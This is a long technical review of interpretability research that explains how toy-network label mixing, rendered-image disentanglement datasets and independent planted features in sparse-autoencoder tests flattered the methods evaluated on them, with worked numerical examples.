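Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues derived this equivalence in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The mixing matrix M adds small multiples of all the other inputs to each label. They trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on these labels, with no embedding or residual connection, and reproduced the original results.

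Extra noise in the labels can lower the loss, even though it raises the loss of a naive network that ignores it. An active input causes 99 small errors, whose squares add up to about 99 × 1/1000 × 1/3 = 0.033 on average. The naive network would therefore score about 0.116, and the 0.0833 baseline applies only to clean labels, as Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge. Braun and colleagues had also looked at the overlaps, but as a possible source of noise in the outputs, and found that most of that noise came from the neurons.

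A simplified case shows how mixing can help. Suppose one input is active and all the weights in W_in are non-negative, as most are in the trained network. The neurons then output zero for negative inputs, and for positive inputs they act as the linear map W_out W_in, which can carry at most 50 independent directions. With clean labels, this map should copy each input to its own output, which makes all 100 directions equally important. A map limited to 50 therefore loses at least half of the total, whichever 50 it keeps, and the loss cannot fall below 0.0833. With mixing, the map should equal I + M, which is stronger in some directions than in others. Fifty neurons can keep the strong directions and drop the weak ones, which can lower the loss by more than the mixing raises it.

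### Removing the mixing

Setting M to zero doesn't change the intended task, which is to compute 100 ReLU functions. If the network had been computing them in superposition, it should still have beaten the naive loss. But it failed to beat that loss when Bhagat and colleagues trained it on these clean labels with sparse inputs.

Replacing M with a random symmetric matrix brought the advantage back and reproduced the original loss almost exactly, so the embedding mattered only because of the mixing it caused. As the mixing increased from zero, the loss fell until the standard deviation of the matrix's entries reached about 0.03, and then began to rise. The original network, with its 1,000 dimensions, happened to be close to the best value.

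Noise sometimes helps training find a good solution that it would otherwise miss, and the solution may then work without the noise. Bhagat and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by training a network on mixed labels and then on clean ones. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level after the switch, so the mixing had not just helped training find a solution that also worked on clean labels.

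The weights were further evidence that the network used M. Each neuron read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly within the 50 dimensions where M is strongest, and the network made little use of the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues then built a network from M alone, without training. They approximated M as the product of two smaller matrices, one of them without negative entries (a method called semi-non-negative matrix factorization), and used the two factors as W_out and W_in. This network's loss was below 0.0833 over a range of mixing sizes, and it fell and rose again much as the trained networks' loss did.

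It never reached as low a loss as the trained network, though, and its weights were less sparse. M alone is enough to beat the naive baseline, but the factorization does not explain all of the trained network's performance or the form of its weights. Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the trained network, and they hedge their title with "probably". The trained network also does respond to all 100 inputs with shared neurons. The tests show only that a loss below 0.0833 is not enough to infer computation in superposition.

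The check resembles standardizing simulated causal data. In both cases, researchers removed a suspected regularity, left the question unchanged, and tested whether the effect survived. Bhagat and colleagues could also vary the regularity's size and remove it after training, which makes their case stronger than a single comparison would. But the check requires someone to suspect the right regularity first, and here they saw it only when they rewrote the labels from the neurons' side of the residual connection.

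### A fourth-power loss

Removing the residual connection was not enough to produce computation in superposition, because sharing neurons does little to reduce squared error. Suppose a single input has the value 1 and the labels are clean. The naive network has an error of 1 for half the inputs and none for the rest, so its squared error averages 0.5. A network that shares neurons evenly could return 0.5 on the correct output for every input and leak small amounts into the other 99 outputs, with squares that add up to 0.25, so its squared error would also be 0.5. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the naive network still averages 0.5, but the sharing network averages about 0.06 because the small leaks add almost nothing.

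Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made both changes in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removing the residual connection and training the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error. Heimersheim had also worked on the original network and on its refutation. To measure how evenly the new network treated the inputs, they computed the error for each one and divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. This coefficient of variation is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half are zero and the rest are equal. Under squared error it was 0.999, which matches the naive solution. With the fourth power, and with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

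They also compared the network with their best baseline without superposition, which computes half the functions exactly and adds a constant offset to the remaining outputs. The baseline's fourth-power loss was about 26 times as high as the network's. Fourth powers exaggerate differences, and the fourth root of 26 is about 2.3, so the gap in typical error is much smaller. It is still substantial, and this time the labels contain no mixing that could explain it.

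The mechanism is also clearer than in the original. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the codewords identify the inputs, they took the activation values produced by one input and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the largest output was the second input's. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active, and hardly on their exact values.

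Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others, and a scale for the output weights, which nearly invert the input weights. A network built from this description had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The choice of codewords hardly mattered, since a designed set with small overlaps did about as well, at 1.12 times. The remaining difference in loss comes from variations in the individual weights that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. When they put the random embedding back without the residual connection, training produced the same solution, so the embedding had done harm only through that connection.

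Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They measured how much features interfere when a linear readout recovers each one, and compared this with the mathematical minimum. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained with squared error, and almost exactly the minimum in networks trained with fourth-power error. They warn that random directions also come very close to the minimum. Low interference is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything in particular, and the codeword-swap test gives stronger evidence because it intervenes on the network.

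### What remains of the decomposition results

Braun and colleagues had built the original network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, and is designed to use few of them on any one input. Braun and colleagues reported that APD recovered the "ground truth mechanisms" with small errors, because it found a component for each of the 100 functions.

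That ground truth was partly an expectation about what training would produce. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied a successor method, SPD, to the same kind of network. SPD splits each weight matrix into simpler pieces and learns which ones it can randomly weaken without changing the output. Like APD, it found 100 pieces for the input weights, one per input. For the output weights, APD had found about one component per input, while SPD found 50 pieces that acted together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they were originally unsure which result was correct. They concluded that a badly chosen setting had made APD's answer wrong, and cited SPD's closer match to the original weights. They may well be right, but there was no independent answer for the output weights to score either method against.

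The 100 input pieces are also weaker evidence than they seem. Any matrix of input weights can be split exactly into one piece per input by taking its columns, and when inputs are rarely active together, few of those pieces are needed at a time. A network trained only to reproduce the mixing term Mx could be split the same way. Finding 100 pieces shows that the network uses all 100 inputs, which the naive solution would not, but not what it computes from them. Nothing in the reported decompositions showed that the network was fitting a mixing matrix.

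Some of the results still hold. The pieces SPD found closely match the network's weights, and that match doesn't depend on why training produced those weights. The tests on Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition are also unaffected, because that model has no residual connection. Both papers also used versions of the compressed-computation network with its neurons spread over two or three layers. These versions have the same random embedding and residual connection, so the same mixing term enters their labels, although Bhagat and colleagues examined only the one-layer version.

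The success of APD and SPD on this network is not evidence that they can untangle real computation in superposition, though it doesn't show that they would fail either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run both methods on the repaired network, where the codewords provide an answer defined without either method. The network trained on clean labels with squared error would also be a useful test, since it uses only half its inputs and a sound method should therefore find only about 50 active input pieces.

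## Synthetic image datasets that suited the methods tested on them

Researchers in disentangled representation learning spent years trying to recover known factors from artificial images before interpretability researchers planted features in artificial activations. They start from pictures that vary in a few ways, such as the shape, size and position of an object, and try, usually without labels, to learn a short list of numbers, called a code, in which each number follows just one of those factors. An SAE has much the same task with features in place of factors, so this field is the closest precedent for tests of feature recovery. The leading disentanglement methods scored well partly because the rendered images happened to vary in the directions those methods favour.

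### Images with known factors

The most widely used dataset, dSprites, contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. A program drew one image for every combination of shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Shapes3D contains 480,000 renderings of an object in a room. Its six factors are floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and object angle. In both datasets, every combination appears equally often, so the factors are exactly independent.

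One common score is the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For each factor, the MIG takes the mutual information between the factor and the most informative coordinate of the code, subtracts the value for the second most informative coordinate, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the total information it contains. For example, a factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best coordinate reveals 1.5 bits and the next 0.5, the factor scores (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The MIG is the average over all factors.

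### Why a β-VAE favours directions of high variance

Most of the leading methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an SAE, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but its code is short and noisy. For each image, the encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ for every coordinate j, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the means plus random noise of those sizes. The β-VAE minimises

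‖image − reconstruction‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The second part is zero when every mean is 0 and every noise level is 1, and the code then carries no information about the image. Making a coordinate more precise lowers the reconstruction error but raises this penalty, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the error.

The formula has no term for factors. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced the method's success to the noise, which the encoder adds to each coordinate separately. Suppose images vary in two directions at right angles, with a standard deviation of 3 along one and 1 along the other, and the code has two coordinates of variance 1. If each coordinate follows one direction, the decoder multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1, and the noise causes an average squared error of 9σ₁²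 + σ₂², where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in the two coordinates. If the code is turned by 45 degrees, each coordinate moves the image in both directions, and the error is 5σ₁² + 5σ₂².

When the noise is small, its effect on the penalty depends almost entirely on the product σ₁²σ₂². With that product fixed at 0.0001, the best noise levels give an error of 0.06 for the aligned code and 0.10 for the turned code. The aligned code does better because it can have less noise where the image varies most and more noise elsewhere. If both standard deviations were 3, the two codes would have the same error at the same penalty, and training would not favor either.

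Principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the same directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a simplified linear VAE aligns its code just as PCA does. A non-linear VAE seems to do something similar among images that differ only slightly.

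Rendered scenes suit this preference well. In Shapes3D, changing the wall colour affects only the wall's pixels and changing the floor colour only the floor's, so the two changes are at right angles in pixel space.

### The images do not determine the factors

Methods could not score highly without such a preference. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the true factors. Any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have exactly the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on every original factor.

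The proof builds such a transformation by first replacing each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then converting each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve. The resulting variables are independent and Gaussian, and stay so under any rotation. The proof then applies a rotation that mixes all of them and reverses the first two conversions to get the new variables.

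Suppose size and position are both uniform between 0 and 1, and an object has size 0.50 and position 0.84. The matching values on a standard bell curve are 0 and 1. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to new variables of 0.24 and 0.76. If only the size changes, rising to 0.84, both new variables change, to 0.50 and 0.92.

Now imagine a second renderer that receives the mixed variables, converts them back to size and position, and draws the same picture. It produces the same images with the same frequencies. A method that sees only images cannot tell which renderer made them, so a code that matches one set of variables perfectly is thoroughly mixed with respect to the other. (Planted sparse features can be ambiguous too, though under different conditions.)

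A method that consistently returns the experimenter's answer must be using something besides the observed distribution, as with causal graphs in the same equivalence class. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires both an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) and data that fit that bias. They left open the possibility of success in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias can use.

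### More than 12,000 models

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, six regularization strengths for each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a good run with a poor setting scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

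Picking out the good runs required the known factors, because reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels were little help. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended study by the same team with over 14,000 models, took the setting that scored best on one dataset and metric and compared it with a randomly chosen setting. On the same dataset and metric but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one in 81.9 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 59.6 per cent on a different dataset, and to 52.7 per cent, close to chance, when the metric was different too.

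Different metrics could rank the same models in opposite orders. The extended study shows two models trained on Shapes3D whose codes look about equally disentangled. The first scored 0.66 on the MIG and 0.77 on a second metric, DCI disentanglement, while the second scored 0.33 and 0.94. DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor, while the MIG measures whether each factor has only one informative coordinate. If two coordinates both encode wall colour and nothing else, the MIG drops but DCI disentanglement does not. This duplication can easily occur when a code has more coordinates than there are factors, and Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten coordinates.

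### Changing the variance while keeping the factors

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether VAEs' scores were due to the variance structure of the images. They wanted to change that structure without changing the factors, much as standardizing simulated causal data changes the variances but not the causal graph.

They first trained a β-VAE many times on the original images and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. The low-scoring run had found a different alignment, in which single coordinates mixed several factors. They then trained a small network to turn an image's factors into a faint pattern to add to the image. The network was trained to make the images easier to rebuild from the mixed code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. They altered every image this way, then retrained all the methods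 from scratch.

The altered images still come from the same independent factors. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues made another version of each dataset with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
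| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, all four VAE-based methods lost more than half their score. The β-VAE's 0.09 is close to no disentanglement, since an ordinary autoencoder, whose alignment is arbitrary, scored 0.06 on the original images. Random noise did not lower the scores on this dataset, so the drop did not happen simply because the altered images are harder to process. When Zietlow and colleagues varied each method's main setting, very strong regularization brought some of the score back, but only once the models had begun to shut down coordinates they needed.

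The unaffected method was permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE. It learns from sequences of images and relies on how the factors persist over time. Its score did not change, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered data. SlowVAE also learns from sequences, and theory guarantees that it can identify the factors if its assumptions hold, yet its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Its success on the original images evidently depended more on their variance structure than on those assumptions.

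The evidence from dSprites is weaker because random noise alone lowered several scores, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the targeted change did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little from one another that noise hides the less visible factors, such as orientation. The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43 after the targeted change, and to 0.56 with noise alone.

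Zietlow and colleagues optimized the alteration against β-VAEs only, but it also defeated three other VAE-based methods, which suggests that all four relied on the same regularity. The failure of β-VAEs alone would be weaker evidence, because an alteration optimized to defeat a method will usually succeed. The experiment shows where the scores came from, but they leave open whether photographs of real scenes also have the regularity.

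### Factors that occur together

The factors in the standard datasets are also independent, which is unusual in real data. Tall people tend to have long feet, but in a dataset built like dSprites, short people would have long feet just as often. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to find out what happens when two factors are correlated.

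They first proved that when factors are correlated, as height and foot length are, the usual objective favors a code that mixes them over the correct code, which gives each factor its own coordinate. A VAE's penalty treats the coordinates as independent, so a model with the correct code would generate too many short people with long feet. It can match the data perfectly only if its code mixes the factors. Locatello and colleagues had already shown that when the factors are independent, the correct code and the mixed ones fit equally well.

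Träuble and colleagues sampled images so that two chosen factors tended to rise together. They then measured how hard the two were to separate in the learned code, with higher scores meaning more mixing. For object size and angle in Shapes3D, the score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew, while the typical score for other pairs stayed near 0.09. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate of the code often followed size and angle rising together, and another followed the small deviations from that pattern. The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the score for orientation and horizontal position rose from 0.11 to 0.17. Metrics averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem.

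A little extra information fixed much of the problem. With 100 labelled images, a simple correction lowered the worst Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect DCI scores, even when factors were strongly correlated.

Labels do not help, however, if the method still insists on independent coordinates. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, showed this in a linear example with two factors correlated at 0.8 and slightly noisy measurements. Ordinary regression on the true factors explained 91.9 per cent of their variance. Requiring the two predictions to be uncorrelated cut this to 69.8 per cent, because the factors themselves are correlated. Requiring independence only once the value of a factor is known gave 90.9 per cent, and the result stayed the same on new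 data without the correlation, where ordinary regression dropped to 87.6. The assumption of independence had looked harmless on datasets that satisfied it exactly. (Correlated features raise a similar problem for SAEs.)

### Photographs of a robot arm

The theorem can also be used to defend VAEs. If every method without labels needs an inductive bias, having one is not a fault in itself. A preference for directions of high variance would be a fault only if it did not help on real images.

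Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built the MPI3D dataset to test this. It has over a million photographs of a robot arm holding an object, in which seven factors vary, including the object's colour, shape and size and the positions of two joints. They also rendered the same scenes twice, once realistically enough that the images are hard to tell from photographs and once in a simplified style. They trained 270 models with the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues.

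Codes learned on rendered images worked poorly on photographs, even when the renderings were realistic. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports β-TCVAE's scores on a metric that tests whether one can tell from the code which factor an experimenter has held fixed. A model trained on renderings scored 0.58 on renderings and 0.36 on photographs. A partly supervised method fell from 0.95 to 0.49, so a lack of labels cannot fully explain the drop.

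However, a β-TCVAE trained directly on the photographs also scored 0.58. Its bias suited the photographs about as well as the renderings, which gives the defence limited support. MPI3D has real optics but keeps the design of a synthetic dataset. The team photographed every combination of factors in a closed, evenly lit box, so the factors are uncorrelated and nothing obscures the object. Photographs taken outside a laboratory have the correlations that Träuble and colleagues found damaging.

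Model and settings choices transferred from simulation to photographs better than the codes did. Gondal and colleagues chose the model and settings that did best in simulation, then trained that model on the photographs with the same settings. It beat a random choice 72 per cent of the time when the simulation was realistic and, surprisingly, 78 per cent when it was simplified. Locatello and colleagues found much lower rates, 52.7 to 59.6 per cent, for transfer between unrelated datasets. But Gondal and colleagues had built their simulation from the design files of the apparatus, and nobody has a comparable plan of the features in a language model.

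More recently, *Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) also found partial transfer. Models trained on synthetic image pairs that differed in one factor kept some of their disentanglement when applied to real images. The paper still described the field as not having shown its full potential on real images, and gave correlated factors, image resolution and the shortage of labels as reasons.

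### Explicit assumptions, familiar datasets

By 2025 many researchers stated their inductive biases openly, as Locatello and colleagues had urged. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) presents a method in which the bias can be replaced. The method combines pieces of the codes of two images and trains the encoder so that the combination decodes to a realistic picture. The bias is the rule for choosing the pieces. The rule for attributes such as colour takes each piece from only one of the two images, since a face, for example, has only one nose. The rule for separate objects allows any selection of pieces. On Shapes3D, the method's DCI score was 0.887 with the attribute rule and 0.127 with the object rule. On a dataset of scenes with several objects, the object rule did better. Only the rule changed, so the comparison directly measures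 how much a score depends on the match between bias and data.

The datasets have changed less than the methods. Jung and colleagues still tested attributes on Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of rendered cars. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) assumes that the data's distribution has sharp jumps lined up with the factors, and tests its method on Shapes3D partly because that dataset does not clearly meet the assumption. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) extends the tests to video, audio and air-quality measurements, but keeps versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), an interpretability study that compares VAEs for images and tabular data, uses dSprites as its only image dataset and warns that its conclusions about images may apply only to dSprites.

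An image in dSprites does not always determine the shape's orientation, which is one of the planted answers, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. *DSReg* (2026) proves that its method recovers the factors under stated conditions, but it had to restrict orientation to a quarter turn because the full range breaks those conditions for every method.

Part of the field has moved to causal representation learning, which allows factors to influence one another and usually relies on extra information, such as experiments that shift one factor at a time. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on a real optical device. A camera photographs a light source through two polarizing filters, and the factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights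 and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary supervised model can predict all five factors from the images, but none of the three methods recovered them consistently.

One of the three shows how much a small difference between simulation and reality can matter. Gamella and colleagues trained a simple network to imitate the camera and used it to generate artificial images for the same device settings. The method's mean correlation coefficient with the true factors was 0.891 on these images and 0.285 on the real photographs. The main difference is that the real photographs contain noise from the flickering light source and the sensors. The simulator leaves this noise out, and the method's implementation assumes there is none. Most of the methods failed even on the artificial images. Gamella and colleagues observe that researchers mostly test new methods of this type on synthetic data generated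 to fit each method's assumptions.

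## Independent sparse features in toy data, and correlated features in real models

The simplest artificial activations suit SAEs, much as the rendered images in disentanglement research suited VAEs. They are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, and their features occur independently. Features of real text occur together, form hierarchies and differ greatly in frequency. SynthSAEBench reproduces some of this structure, but the amount is a guess about how much real models contain.

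### Independence in the generator and in the penalty

In the 2022 toy model of superposition, Elhage and colleagues drew each feature independently, so the presence of one gives no information about another. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When S is 0.99, any two features are both nonzero on about one input in 10,000. They justified sparsity with examples from real data, where most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. But their main geometric analysis used features that were independent, equally common and equally important because that case was easier to reason about.

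SAE training contains a matching assumption. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read the SAE objective as a Bayesian estimate, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability. The basic penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' activations, so the prior is proportional to

e^(−λz₁) · e^(−λz₂) · e^(−λz₃) · …

The prior is a product with one factor per latent, so the latents are independent under it, and the exponential factors make large activations unlikely. The reconstruction error can outweigh this prior, so an SAE won't necessarily fail on correlated features, but a test on independent features can't show whether it does.

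Particular SAE designs add their own assumptions, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives several of them from the encoders. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limit. TopK activates the same number of latents, k, for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. In the paper's test on five synthetic clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

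Hindupur and colleagues then built a new design, SpaDE, which activates the latents whose learned prototypes are nearest to the input. In a two-dimensional test, it isolated one cluster perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU never exceeded an F1 of 0.5 on that cluster. However, they acknowledge that SpaDE assumes distance separates concepts, and the test data consisted of clusters separated by distance. SpaDE also did best on activations from a small transformer and an image model. This is better evidence, although the concepts scored were parts of speech and image classes, which are again mutually exclusive groups.

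### Correlated features in the 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied independent features and also ran several small experiments on correlations between features, which they considered essential for understanding superposition in real networks. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are zero, but their values are otherwise independent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

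With two correlated pairs of features and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, so features that occurred together did not interfere. It put anti-correlated features in opposite directions, where they could share a dimension because they never occurred together. With three correlated pairs, the network could not keep partners at right angles, so it arranged all six features as a hexagon with partners side by side. It does not do this with six independent features.

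When the features were also common, correlated pairs began to merge. The network stored a single direction for (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference between a and b. No pair merged while features were active on less than about 5 per cent of inputs, and all three pairs had merged at about 25 per cent. An SAE that returned only the merged direction would then describe the network correctly but miss that the generator had two separate features.

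These experiments show that correlation changes the geometry even in a very small network. But the correlations are extreme, because the features in a set either always occur together or never do. Elhage and colleagues said they were far from a comprehensive theory of features that differ in frequency, importance or correlation.

### Co-occurrence in real text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network on words from Wikipedia. Each of its 10,000 features records whether a particular common word appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are still known exactly, but their frequencies and correlations come from real text.

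When features are correlated, interference between overlapping directions can help the network, although the usual account of superposition treats it as something the network has to filter out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "Beatles" adds 0.4 to the output for "Beatles", the surnames of three band members add 0.3 each to the same output, and a constant subtracts 0.5. If "Beatles" appears alone, the sum is −0.1 and the ReLU returns 0. If all four words appear, the sum is 0.8, close to the correct value of 1. If one surname appears without "Beatles", the sum is −0.2 and the ReLU returns 0.

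The trained network behaved much like this. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when no other word was active, but on real passages it explained more than half the variance of that feature. In 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of that feature.

Related words also had similar directions when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights, as language model training usually does. The months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have found such clusters and circles in language models, whereas the standard toy data gives pentagons and other regular shapes.

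Their network is only a single-layer autoencoder, and words are a crude substitute for a language model's features. But it shows that correlations between features can be reflected in their geometry, which a planted-feature benchmark can easily miss. If the experimenter draws directions at random and then makes some features co-occur, the data will contain correlations without the matching geometry.

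### Frequency, time and shape in language models

Some features of real models do not seem to be sparse. SAEs trained on language models often have latents that are active on a large share of inputs, and researchers have suspected that these latents are artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace that these latents represent and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs developed far fewer dense latents, which suggests that such latents reflect something in the activations. At the other extreme, word frequencies have a long tail of rare words. In one of Prieto and colleagues' networks, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but 4,073 others needed a non-linear readout.

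Features also persist from one token to the next. A text about Harry Potter remains about Harry Potter for many tokens. But SAE training adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that tokens are independent. Lubana and colleagues tested this on two language models by reconstructing each activation from earlier activations in the same text. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. Some of this would happen by chance, since any 500 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions capture about 22 per cent of a random vector's variance. But the activations had more temporal structure than artificial sequences whose statistics stayed constant over time.

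The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also rose with position in the text, which conflicts with using a fixed number of active latents per token. Lubana and colleagues proved that if an SAE can use no more latents than the local dimension of the activations, it must switch to different latents even between neighbouring points to reconstruct them accurately. Standard planted-feature data cannot reveal this problem because its samples are independent.

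Other features may be curved. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, varied one concept at a time in simple sentences and recorded the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours lay along curves or curved surfaces, which are examples of manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the structure affects what the model does.

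Curves like these may not rule out ordinary linear features. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the planted features are twelve separate months, yet their directions form a circle. They contrast this with networks trained on modular addition, where the circle comes from a continuous quantity the network needs for its calculation. Moving gradually between two points would probably change the output smoothly in both kinds of network, so this intervention alone does not distinguish them.

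An SAE can represent a curve in at least two ways. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the whole curve, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on real activations do a mixture of both, which makes the curve hard to recognise from any single latent. On artificial sums of known manifolds, an SAE with 512 latents came closest to the compact solution, in which a small group spans the space, when about four latents were active. It did worse with fewer or more. This testbed also makes the convenient assumption, taken from their theory, that manifolds add together. They say explicitly that they don't claim real networks work this way.

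### How a narrow SAE mixes two features

Correlation causes the most obvious problems when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that such an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by blending features that occur together.

A simple example has two features, f₁ and f₂, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Feature f₂ occurs only with f₁, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". On 30 per cent of inputs f₁ is present alone, on 10 per cent both are present, and on the rest neither is. The SAE has one latent, uses the same unit vector l to encode and decode, and has no bias terms. It reconstructs an activation a as (l·a)l, so its squared error is ‖a‖² − (l·a)².

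If l is turned by an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, the error is sin²θ when f₁ is present alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present. The average is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ ≈ 17 degrees. The best latent is therefore about 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂.

| Input | Probability | Error if l = f₁ | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
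| f₁ and f₂ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent has 30 per cent less error than the correct one. A sparsity penalty barely changes this. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.040 to the correct latent's loss and 0.041 to the mixed latent's. The problem would not show up in the usual scores either, because the mixed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with f₁ and activates on exactly the inputs where f₁ is present. If f₁ usually occurred with f₂ (with probability 0.1 alone and 0.3 together), the angle between the mixed latent and f₁ would grow to 40 degrees and their similarity would fall to 0.76.

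Chanin and colleagues also trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features. Its latent matched f₁ exactly, and the decoder's constant term absorbed the average amount of f₂. A test on independent features would therefore have missed the mixing that correlated features can cause. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent included a negative amount of f₂. When they were positively correlated but could also occur separately, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing.

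An SAE with enough latents learned the correct features in the correlated and anti-correlated cases. In a strict hierarchy, a second latent leads instead to feature absorption, where the general latent is inactive when the specific one is active. Some earlier testbeds included correlations but gave the SAE enough latents. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 512 features in groups, with exponentially falling frequencies. They gave their SAEs exactly 512 latents and set the number active at once to the true value, 36, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

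Even with enough latents, an SAE may fail to recover features that occur together too often. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its own SAE training method clearly recovered planted features only when a measure of co-occurrence was below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

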